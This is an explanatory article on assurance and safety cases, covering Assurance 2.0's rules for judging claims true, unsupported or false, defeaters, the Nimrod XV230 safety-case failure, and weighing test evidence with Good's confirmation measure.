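# Judging Claims False in Assurance Arguments: Refutation, Defeaters and How Verdicts Spread

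## Assurance cases and the three verdicts on a claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property. The property is usually safety, and engineers then call the argument a safety case, but it can also be security or reliability. Companies and regulators use assurance cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, and AI developers have begun to write them for their most capable models. Reviewers judge a case claim by claim, and have usually chosen between two verdicts: the case supports the claim, or it does not yet do so. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) proposed a third verdict, that the claim is false, and worked out rules for how this verdict affects the claims around it.

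*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea of a safety argument to the 1970s, when the "structured safety case" first required an argument for how a system's design and its tests combine to make it safe. In the 1990s, engineers gave the argument itself a structure of claims resting on evidence. Many of them still use two notations from that decade, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

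An argument is necessary because testing alone cannot show that a system is safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate how much testing an airliner would need. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of an aircraft type, which is 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. At about 90 minutes a flight, the failure rate can be no higher than roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if nothing else is known about a system that has run for *n* hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failure. Engineers would therefore need some 10⁹ hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, testing would take more than a century. Regulators still certify aircraft, and the safety record supports their decisions. Their confidence must therefore also rest on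 an understanding of the design, its hazards and what the engineers did about them. An assurance case sets out that understanding in a form that other people can check.

A system's developers normally write its assurance case, and assessors, such as a regulator or an outside reviewer, examine it. The assessors do not redo the developers' work, though they may commission analyses of their own. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends that assessors finish with a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system, their view of the case and their decision on deployment. A missing piece is normal while the developers are still building the case, but a disaster if the assessors find it still missing at the final evaluation.

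### Claims, steps and evidence

A small example comes from a tutorial by the NASA researcher Michael Holloway, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. A teenager, Jon, asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to the game, and the father wants to see an assurance case. Holloway's version has four subclaims. Cut down to two, and with a condition added to join them to the conclusion, it runs:

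- Top claim: Tim is a safe driver.
- First subclaim: Tim has satisfied all legal requirements for driving.
- Second subclaim: Tim has not been in an accident.
- Sideclaim: anyone who meets the legal requirements and has had no accident is a safe driver.

Suppose Jon offers a copy of Tim's license as evidence for the first subclaim and a record from Tim's insurer for the second. Jon is then the developer of the case, and his father is the assessor.

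The top claim is the parent claim of the two subclaims, and the argument step that connects them includes a written justification for the inference. In a real case, each subclaim would have its own subclaims, and so on down to the evidence, forming a tree. (Strictly, it is a graph, since one claim may be used in several steps.) The part of the case beneath a claim is its subcase.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, originally allowed only five kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as in Jon's argument. Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, and substitution moves from a claim about one property or model to a claim about another. Calculation derives a claim from the values in its subclaims, and evidence incorporation attaches evidence to a claim. The method's software, Clarissa, comes from Honeywell, the safety consultancy Adelard, the research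 institute SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas.

### Validity and soundness

An argument is valid when each claim that a step relies on exactly matches the conclusion of the part below it, everything connects to a single top claim, and every branch ends in evidence or an openly marked assumption. For example, an argument is invalid if its top step relies on "Tim has not been in an accident" but the conclusion of the part below is "Tim has not been in an accident this year". A computer could find this fault by comparing the wording of the two claims, without interpreting them.

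To be sound, an argument must also have steps and evidence that deserve belief. Suppose both places have the same sentence, "Tim has not been in an accident", but the insurer's record goes back only one year. The argument is now valid but unsound, and a person has to notice the problem. For that person's judgment, Assurance 2.0 requires "indefeasible" confidence, which means that the developers have considered and answered doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision.

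The Clarissa tool treats every step and every piece of evidence as sound until someone attaches an objection. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to having users tick each step they find convincing, because an objection, unlike a tick, can include the reason for the disagreement. How much a computed verdict of "true" means therefore depends on whether anyone has looked for objections, since a case that nobody has challenged gets the same verdicts as one that has survived many challenges.

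### Why each step should be deductive

In some early assurance cases the line from subclaims to parent showed only how the developers had divided up the work. Later readings made it a logical relation, which could be inductive (the subclaims suggest the parent) or deductive (they guarantee it). Practice has often settled for inductive steps. Assurance 2.0 asks for deductive ones wherever possible, so each step has the form

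sideclaim ∧ subclaim₁ ∧ … ∧ subclaimₙ ⊃ parent claim

where ∧ stands for "and" and ⊃ for "implies". As far as logic goes, the sideclaim is one more subclaim. The reason for setting it apart is practical. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, observe that the conditions under which a step holds are often the main source of remaining doubt, and that people examine them best when they stand in the open.

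In Jon's argument, for example, the two subclaims by themselves only suggest that Tim is a safe driver, since a boy who passed his test last week satisfies both. Bloomfield and Rushby write that an inductive step "harbors an anonymous doubt". The sideclaim makes that doubt specific by stating what the father would have to believe, that anyone with a license and no accidents is a safe driver. Once written down, this claim looks weak. Jon might respond with Holloway's other two subclaims, that Tim has a reputation for driving safely and that nothing in his life at present would make him drive worse than usual. He might also cite research on young male drivers, which experts would develop and check outside the case.

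This approach is called Natural Language Deductivism, originally a term of abuse that the philosopher Trudy Govier used for theories that treat ordinary argument as if it were proof. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that it misdescribes debate, but hold that a safety argument should meet the stricter standard, and they adopt the label "with pride". A harder problem is that some sideclaims are impossible to establish. Most safety cases split the top claim over a list of hazards, and the sideclaim is then that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that nobody can know this, and that such a step really amounts to knowing of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. They therefore ask that premises be "reasonable or plausible", and the conclusion then has the same status. The deductive form doesn't reduce the uncertainty, but it does put it in a specific premise that a critic can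 challenge.

### The two-verdict scheme and its blind spots

Before defeaters came in, Clarissa needed only two verdicts, true and unsupported. It worked upward from the bottom of the tree by rules that Bloomfield and colleagues set out:

- An assumption, meaning a claim that the developers have marked as such and justified, is true.
- A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A claim that refers to a separate case takes the verdict on that case's top claim, or is unsupported if there is no such verdict.
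- The claim directly above a piece of evidence is true if the evidence is present and unsupported if it is missing. (This lowest claim merely describes the evidence, for instance "the insurer's record lists no accident".)
- Any other parent claim is true if its sideclaim and all its subclaims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.

If Jon has both documents and his father accepts the sideclaim as an assumption, the top claim is true. Without the insurer's record, the second subclaim becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim. A single gap has this effect in a case of any size, so an "unsupported" verdict on the top claim does not show how much work remains. For a purely positive argument under construction, the scheme does what its users need by showing which parts are finished and which are not.

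The scheme works less well once somebody finds out that a claim is wrong. If nobody has asked the insurer about Tim, the accident claim has nothing beneath it and is unsupported. If the insurer replies and the record lists two collisions, the claim is wrong, but the scheme has no verdict for that, so an honest developer can only leave it as unsupported. The two situations look the same on the diagram, although the developer needs to write to the insurer in the first case and find a different driver in the second.

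The same problem arises with objections. Suppose the father objects that Tim's license has expired. His objection is itself a claim, and it is unsupported because it has no argument or evidence beneath it. Jon fetches the license and finds that it is valid for another year. This shows the objection is false, but the scheme can record it only as true or unsupported, so it stays unsupported, as it was before Jon checked. If Jon deletes it, his mother, who has the same worry the next day, has to start again from nothing. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep such exchanges for later developers or assessors who have the same doubt.

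### Defeaters

A recorded objection is called a defeater. The term comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished two kinds in 1987. A rebutting defeater attacks a claim, for example "Tim hit a parked car in March." An undercutting defeater attacks the step from subclaims to parent claim, for example "Tim got his license last week, so his clean record means little." Both subclaims may still be true. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein later added the undermining defeater, which attacks evidence, for example "The insurer's record lists only the accidents that somebody reported." It is part of their work on eliminative argumentation, a method that builds confidence by removing doubts. A set of slides on that method, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives an undercutting example closer to engineering, which is that success in tests shows that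 a system works unless the tests missed important conditions.

Writers draw the boundaries differently. Bloomfield and Rushby in 2020 counted insufficient evidence as undercutting, but under Weinstock's scheme it would often be undermining. In practice, the person who raises a doubt may be unable to classify it. In the 2022 version of their report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby describe someone who suspects that a mathematical proof about a program mishandles processes running at the same time. Until that person investigates, the fault could lie in the claim, the evidence, the argument or the system itself. Assurance 2.0 therefore lets a defeater start as little more than "I think there is something wrong here", attached to any part of the tree, and become more specific later.

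As soon as someone attaches even a defeater this vague, the claim it affects and every claim above it become unsupported. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply this rule to advanced AI. They treat a safety case as incomplete, and its top claim as unsupported, until its developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. With a rule this strict, developers need a way to reject bad objections. If the worst verdict on an objection were "unsupported", one careless remark could keep the top claim unsupported until somebody deleted the remark or accepted it as a residual doubt.

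### The third verdict

The 2024 proposal is for the tool to assess whether claims may be false, as well as whether they are true or unsupported. The 2020 paper had already recommended that assessors weigh evidence against the counter-claim, which is the claim's negation, and suggested that a separate team might build a whole "countercase" against the top claim. In the 2022 version of the confidence report, a defeater worked rather like a comment, but could also be a counter-claim with its own subcase. Such a subcase can fail, so the scheme needs a verdict for an objection shown to be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues supplied the rules in May 2024 and noted that Clarissa did not yet support this kind of reasoning.

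Under the three-verdict scheme, a claim is true when all its support is in place and no live objection affects it. It is unsupported when its support is missing, incomplete or under challenge, which leaves open whether the claim is right. It is false when the argument or evidence shows it to be wrong. The accident claim is unsupported while nobody has asked the insurer, and false once the record shows two collisions. The father's objection about the license is also false, so Jon has refuted it. The claim it affected returns to the verdict it would have had without the objection, and the exchange can stay in the case as commentary. If the license had expired, the objection would be true, or "sustained", and Jon would have to change his argument or choose another driver.

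These verdicts show which parts of a case are still in dispute. They are not degrees of belief, and Assurance 2.0 puts numbers on confidence only after scrutiny of the case is complete.

A verdict of false can enter an argument through counter-evidence or an exact defeater. Counter-evidence, such as the list of collisions, contradicts the claim that the developers expected it to support. An exact defeater's claim is the negation of the claim it points to, so if either is true, the other is false. An ordinary objection cannot make a claim false, even when it is correct. Tim got his license last week, which is a good reason to doubt the case for his driving but does not show that he drives badly.

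A defeater can also be marked false without being disproved. Developers may accept an objection as a residual risk, with a justification for why the risk is tolerable, and the scheme then marks that defeater false so that the rest of the argument can stand. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows unrefuted defeaters in a completed argument only on this condition. The verdict is the same whether the developers answered the objection or accepted the risk, so readers have to check the justification to tell which they did.

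"Unsupported" is also ambiguous, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out in a footnote. If the top claim is "the system is safe", "unsupported" means the developers have more work to do before anyone can tell whether the claim is true. If the top claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", then for an outside reader "unsupported" amounts to "false", because an incomplete argument does not establish its conclusion.

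## The Nimrod safety case: unanswered questions counted as safety

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire extinguishing system. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before, had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

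The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes of the loss for the British government and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that the loss would not have happened if the people who wrote the safety case had worked with proper skill and care.

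### How the fire started

Three design changes had brought fuel and a very hot pipe close together. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit supplied by that duct, and in about 1989 it added permanent equipment for air-to-air refueling. The duct ran beside one of the fuel tanks, through a "dry bay" that was supposed to contain no fuel. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct started the fire. He thought the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refueling, and the next most likely was a leaking pipe coupling.

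If he was right about the overflow, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, points out that the duct and the valve that let the fuel out were both working as designed. An analysis limited to how often each part fails would have missed this. Somebody had to ask what would happen if fuel from the valve reached the bay behind it. On earlier RAF flights, fuel from this valve had already run back along the outside of the fuselage and come in again through joints and seals.

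### What the developers left open

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence group that managed the aircraft, was responsible for the third phase. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had yet dealt with them properly, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work.

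According to the executive summary, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The customer could have found this out from the reports, but its project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

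The project team then had to rate the hazards that BAE Systems had left over, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that the basis for these ratings was "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic" and that the fire risk plainly was not tolerable. According to Army Technology, the team's leader gave evidence that the analysis had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre has published, BAE Systems apologized and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

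### The verdicts, with hindsight

Neither the people working on the Nimrod nor Haddon-Cave used the three verdicts. Anyone who applies them now also knows where the fire began, which the engineers of 2004 did not, and can use that knowledge to separate two mistakes.

The first was to treat unsupported claims as true. An open hazard is in effect an unanswered objection to the claim that the aircraft is safe. The Nimrod still had many open hazards at the handover, so its top claim was unsupported. The claim that the risk from the duct was tolerable was also unsupported, since BAE Systems had not assessed the risk properly and the project team rated it without a sound basis. The older choice between "true" and "unsupported" would have been enough to stop the sign-off, without a third verdict, if anyone had applied it.

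The second mistake was to leave false claims untested. The clearest example is the claim that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the duct. There was no such system there. The Military Aviation Authority lists this error along with several others, and in each case somebody could have found the counter-evidence before the accident:

| Claim in the safety case | Counter-evidence |
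|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area. | The area had neither detection nor suppression. |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while the engines start. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight for air conditioning. |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some of the ducting had none. |
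| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours. | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006. |

The last claim was wrong by an enormous margin. If the rate was meant for a whole aircraft, 26 leaks a year would imply 26 million flying hours a year, which would take about 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night, when the RAF had only a few dozen.

The false claim about fire suppression probably did the most harm, because it also affected how people saw the other risks. A fire is less alarming in a bay thought to be protected, and according to the manual, the claim could have discouraged anyone from thinking harder about the hazard. An engineer who looked for the equipment on the aircraft would have found that the claim was false and would have had to reopen every judgment that relied on it.

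The three-verdict scheme could also have hidden the problem, through its rule for residual risks. Rating H73 "Tolerable" had much the same effect as accepting a residual risk does in the scheme. If the project team had recorded the fire hazard as an accepted residual risk, the top claim could have been judged true, and only a reader who checked the justification would have seen how weak it was.

### Confirmation bias

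Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to interpret unclear evidence as support for it. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in a well-known 1960 experiment. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "numbers that go up by two" and proposed only sets that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. Wason said yes each time, and they grew confident, but the actual rule was that the numbers increased. Proposing a set that broke their own rule, such as 1, 2, 7, would have shown them they were wrong.

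People who write a safety case can make the same mistake. If their task is to show that a bay is safe, they will look for features that protect it, and may be pleased to find a document that mentions a suppression system. They have less reason to check whether the system is there.

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the safety case became a matter of writing down what everyone thought they knew. Under the rule of thumb that Bloomfield and Rushby apply to airliners, that record alone gives only about an even chance of another 30 years without failure. The aircraft had also gained permanent refueling equipment in about 1989, so the full combination of design flaws was only some 15 years old when BAE Systems handed over its work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats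 the Review's point that, judging by past incidents alone, the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform could also have seemed safe the day before they were destroyed.

Some warnings might have weakened the belief that the Nimrod was safe. In November 2004, a duct supplying the air-conditioning unit ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call". In a chapter of the Review posted by UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' association, he also found that management had not monitored trends in fuel leaks or analyzed past duct failures. He linked such lapses to years of budget cuts and reorganization.

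Confirmation bias may explain why engineers stopped asking questions after seeing a 30-year record, but it does not explain why the contractor concealed the state of its work or why the adviser signed off reports it had not opened.

### Leveson's advice and the reply to it

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the form of a safety case encourages the bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016, in circulation since 2011), she advises analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. They then succeed by finding hazards and flaws, which is where she thinks safety engineering is most useful. Eliminative argumentation goes further and relies entirely on refutation.

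Leveson also thinks safety cases draw the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator ought to be their adversary, according to Andrew Rae's summary of her view in a System Safety mailing list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod as its example of a related problem, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

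Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the risk is real. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write a safety case once the system is finished, but they count confirmation bias among the credible ones. The usual answer is that developers should make the positive case and other people should attack it. Tim Kelly of the University of York, one of the main developers of GSN, argues that a safety case regime needs one set of skills for building the argument and another for criticizing it, and that organizations often overlook the second. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, works on this basis. Its *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) tells inspectors to expect a case that is "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete", three criteria that the Nimrod safety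 case would have failed.

Others doubt that safety cases cause any special bias. Peter Ladkin, replying to Rae, asked why the engineers who check civil aerospace designs don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew of companies that present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case regulators, and saw no systematic difference in how the assessors worked. These are experienced people's impressions rather than measurements, so they don't settle the matter. The thread also includes a warning for anyone who follows Leveson's advice, which is that an argument can be full of holes even though the system turns out to be acceptably safe. Finding holes therefore shows that the top claim is unsupported, not that it is false.

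The Nimrod safety case raises problems for both sides. It had an independent adviser, so the defenders cannot rely on independence alone; the reviewers must also read the case and be able to criticize it. But changing the goal to showing that the aircraft was unsafe might not have helped either, because a contractor in a hurry could have made a brief attempt and reported that it failed.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" in his 2017 speech. He complained that they tended to be self-fulfilling, because people used them to argue that a platform was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", and he agreed with Kelly and John McDermid, colleagues at York, that the argument should be that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". This is somewhat closer to Leveson's position, since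 a team has to describe a risk before it can claim to control it. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to have a major part in the work.

This last recommendation addresses a problem that a third verdict could not have fixed, which is that somebody still has to supply the counter-evidence. Given a document that described the fire suppression system, the Clarissa tool would have marked that claim true until somebody objected. Any Nimrod crew could have corrected the claim that the duct was in use only while the engines started. But very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, knew that the safety case existed, and all of it could be seen only at one terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

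## A failed test: how evidence makes a claim false

Looking inside the Nimrod's dry bay would have immediately refuted the claim about fire suppression. Test results are usually harder to judge, because a good system can fail a test, and even hundreds of passes don't rule out a bad system. Before reviewers call a claim false, they need to know how strongly the results count against it. To assess this, Bloomfield and colleagues place two claims above each piece of evidence.

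### Measured and useful claims

The measured claim describes what the tests recorded. The useful claim sits above it and states what the record means for the system.

The usual example comes from aircraft software. Engineers write tests from the requirements and track which parts of the program the tests exercise. The measured claim is that the tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding standard that requires them to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The useful claim is that the program has no unreachable code (code that can never run). A substitution step connects the two claims and is justified by a theory of testing that experts maintain outside the case.

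A measured claim is true whenever the evidence is present, so it has to describe the evidence accurately. Developers who wrote "no failures in 1,000 tests" in advance must rewrite it if three tests fail. Likewise, if the tests never ran one branch of the program, the developers must reword the measured claim to record the gap. Reviewers then ask what the gap means. If nobody wrote a test for that branch, the gap shows little and the useful claim is unsupported. But if further analysis finds that no input can reach the branch, the useful claim is false.

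Keeping the claims apart also helps people notice a bad inference between them. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armor to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. It would have been a mistake to infer that the fuselage needed the armor, because the count covered only planes that had survived. It showed that a plane could take heavy damage to the fuselage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting the armor where there were no holes.

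### Why the counter-claim matters

Reviewers might accept a useful claim when P(C | E), the probability of the claim C given the evidence E, is high. The trouble is that it may have been high already. People who believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" would have given its safety a high probability after reading almost any report. Confirmation measures try to isolate what the evidence itself contributes. One, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares the probability of the claim after the evidence with its probability before:

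Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Another comes from wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the counter-claim, ¬C, were true:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

Both measures are positive when the evidence favors the claim, zero when it makes no difference and negative when it counts against the claim. Good's measure also shows how much the evidence changes the odds on the claim. With base-10 logarithms, a value of +2 means that the evidence multiplies those odds by 100. Turing called one unit on this scale a "ban", according to *List of Properties*, Good's own account of the measure.

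The sizes of the two measures are not comparable. If reviewers initially give a claim a 50% chance, the evidence can at most double that, so Keynes's measure cannot exceed +0.3, while Good's measure has no upper limit.

To apply Good's formula, reviewers must ask whether a bad system could have produced the same result. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) found that the measured claim "Passed N tests" fails this check, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't matter. A system that fails once in every 100 demands, for example, would pass 1,000 after about 1,010 attempts. They therefore changed the claim to N successive demands without failure, and no other failures.

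Evidence can fit a claim and still count against it. Good imagined two worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. The first also has 100 ravens, all black, and the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. This fits the claim "all ravens are black", but it is about ten times as likely to happen in the second world, where the claim is false, so Good's measure is −1.

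### The rule, and 1,000 tests

Bloomfield and colleagues turn the measure into a verdict by the following rule. If the measured claim and any sideclaims are true, then:

- strongly positive evidence makes the useful claim true;
- evidence with a measure near zero leaves it unsupported;
- strongly negative evidence, which is counter-evidence, makes it false.

If the measured claim or a sideclaim is not true, the useful claim is unsupported, whichever way the evidence points.

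For an illustration, take a protection system that must shut down a machine on demand. The claim is that it fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and the counter-claim is that it fails on 1 in 100. Engineers run 1,000 independent tests and count *r* failures. Good's measure is then

log₁₀ [ (0.0001 / 0.01)^*r* × (0.9999 / 0.99)^(1000 − *r*) ]

Each pass adds about 0.0043 and each failure subtracts 2, so one failure cancels about 460 passes.

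| Failures in 1,000 tests | Probability if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 100 | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.004% | +4.3 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.04% | +2.3 |
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.22% | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 0.74% | −1.7 |

A clean run is strong evidence for the claim. So is a run with one failure, perhaps surprisingly, because about one in ten systems as good as the claim would fail at least once in 1,000 tests. Two failures are almost neutral and leave the claim unsupported. Three make it false, provided that −1.7 counts as strongly negative. (The claim above it will generally become unsupported, not false.)

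Judging the claim false here does not make the counter-claim true. A system that fails once in 100 demands would, on average, fail about ten times in this test. The three failures fit a rate of about 3 in 1,000 better than the rate in either claim.

### A claim of no faults

Suppose the claim were instead that the software has no faults. One genuine failure would then refute it, just as one white raven refutes "all ravens are black". P(E | C) is zero, so Good's measure is minus infinity and no threshold is needed. But passing tests does little to establish such a claim. If the counter-claim is that the software has a fault that shows up once in a million demands, 1,000 clean tests have a weight of only +0.0004.

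After a failure, developers normally repair the fault and would like to restart the count of test demands. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair made no difference. In one example, the goal is a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands. If testers initially treat every failure rate as equally likely, they need 4,602 demands with no failures, or 9,229 in total with one. If the failure comes on the 1,000th demand, restarting the count would require 4,602 more demands, while keeping the failure in it would require 8,229 more.

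### Who sets the thresholds

The rule depends on what "strongly" means. If it means odds of 10 to 1, so that the thresholds are +1 and −1, three failures make the claim in the table false. If it means 100 to 1, three failures leave the claim unsupported, and a fourth refutes it by bringing the measure to −3.7. A regulator who wanted 1,000 to 1 before accepting the claim would no longer accept it after one failure. The thresholds need not be the same distance from zero, since wrongly accepting a claim may do more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

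Barrett and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that Assurance 2.0 supplies neither a threshold nor a procedure for producing the probabilities. They assume the reason is that both depend too much on the use. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying different numbers to find a suitable threshold, but they don't want the result to become a rigid criterion. They expect most people to apply the ideas informally, with ratings such as "low" and "high". Such ratings may also be the best that reviewers can do with evaluations of AI models.

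This is sensible when the probabilities are guesses, but it lets developers choose a threshold after seeing the results. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting defeaters, warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to look rigorous, and asks for written reasons when someone dismisses an objection. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, has a stronger safeguard. It requires the regulator and the licensee to agree on a plan at the start of a project, including the types of evidence and how each will contribute to the safety demonstration. Such a plan would be a good place to set the thresholds.

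Even with a well-chosen threshold, a confirmation measure shows only how far the evidence should move people's beliefs, not where those beliefs should end up. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result has a weight of +1. Yet if 1% of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having it. With a threshold of +1, the rule would still mark the claim "this person has the disease" true.

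The rule can also make the opposite mistake. Reviewers who had good reason to put the odds that the 1-in-10,000 claim is true at 1,000 to 1 would still put them at about 20 to 1 after three failures, although the rule might mark the claim false. The confidence figures that Assurance 2.0 calculates for a finished case use P(C | E), so they could expose the mistake about the disease. They would not expose a wrong refutation, because the case would never be finished.

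### When the counter-claim is vague

The choice of 1 in 100 as the counter-claim also affected the results. If the counter-claim is 1 in 1,000, the measures for zero to three failures become +0.4, −0.6, −1.6 and −2.6. A run with no failures is then only weak evidence for the claim, and a single failure counts against it. Developers could therefore make their evidence look stronger by comparing their system with a very bad one.

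Using the strict negation of the claim avoids this problem but creates another. "The failure rate is worse than 1 in 10,000" covers every rate from slightly worse to total failure, so it does not determine how likely a clean run would be. *List of Properties* equates the weight of evidence with a simple likelihood ratio only when both hypotheses fully determine the probabilities. Otherwise, reviewers have to decide how likely each rate is and average over the rates.

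How reviewers distribute their belief among the worse failure rates can matter more than the test results. Suppose the claim is still a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. If reviewers treat all worse rates as equally likely, a clean run of 1,000 tests has a weight of +3.0. If they spread their belief evenly over each tenfold range (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and so on), the same run has a weight of +0.7. With one failure in the 1,000 tests, the weights are +2.0 and about zero, respectively.

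Salako and Muhammad take a more cautious approach. Their assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the calculation finds the worst result consistent with them. If those beliefs are so vague that they divide the possible failure rates into only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many demands the software has handled correctly. Salako and Muhammad defend this result against the objection that it is too harsh, saying that it reveals which unfavorable possibilities the evidence has not ruled out. Because of this caution, one version of their method needs 46,861 clean demands to reach the 99% target, about ten times the 4,602 needed before.

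For the three-verdict scheme, a reasonable policy is to compare the claim with several plausible counter-claims and see whether the verdict changes. Three failures count against the 1-in-10,000 claim in both comparisons above, so "false" is a fairly safe verdict. One failure counts for the claim in one comparison and against it in the other, so "unsupported" is the better verdict.

### When the test itself is in doubt

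All of these figures depend on the tests having worked properly. The sideclaims should establish this, for example by showing that the engineers tested the real software, followed a sound procedure and had a trustworthy oracle, the means of judging whether each outcome was correct. EDF Energy (2024) lists similar conditions in slides on testing devices for nuclear plants: testers must generate random tests from a model of how the device will be used, the results must be independent of one another, and the oracle must catch every failure.

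Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an oracle whose developers validated it against the previous version of a system. The requirements have since changed slightly. Without more information, the validation provides no evidence about the changed requirements, so its confirmation measure is zero. The sideclaim that the oracle is sound is therefore unsupported, and so is any useful claim that relies on it.

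Small faults in an oracle can greatly change the weight of test evidence. If an oracle wrongly reports a failure for one in every 1,000 correct outcomes, the three reported failures in the earlier example have a weight of +1.3, not −1.7, because most of them are probably false alarms. If the oracle instead misses nine out of ten failures, the weight of a clean run drops from +4.3 to +0.4.

Dependence between tests can be just as damaging. If the 1,000 tests were ten situations, each repeated 100 times with the same outcome, a clean run would be worth only +0.04. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers what a cautious assessor should conclude from a clean run when the tests may not be independent. In the worst case, the dependence makes a clean run likely for a bad system and unlikely for a good one.

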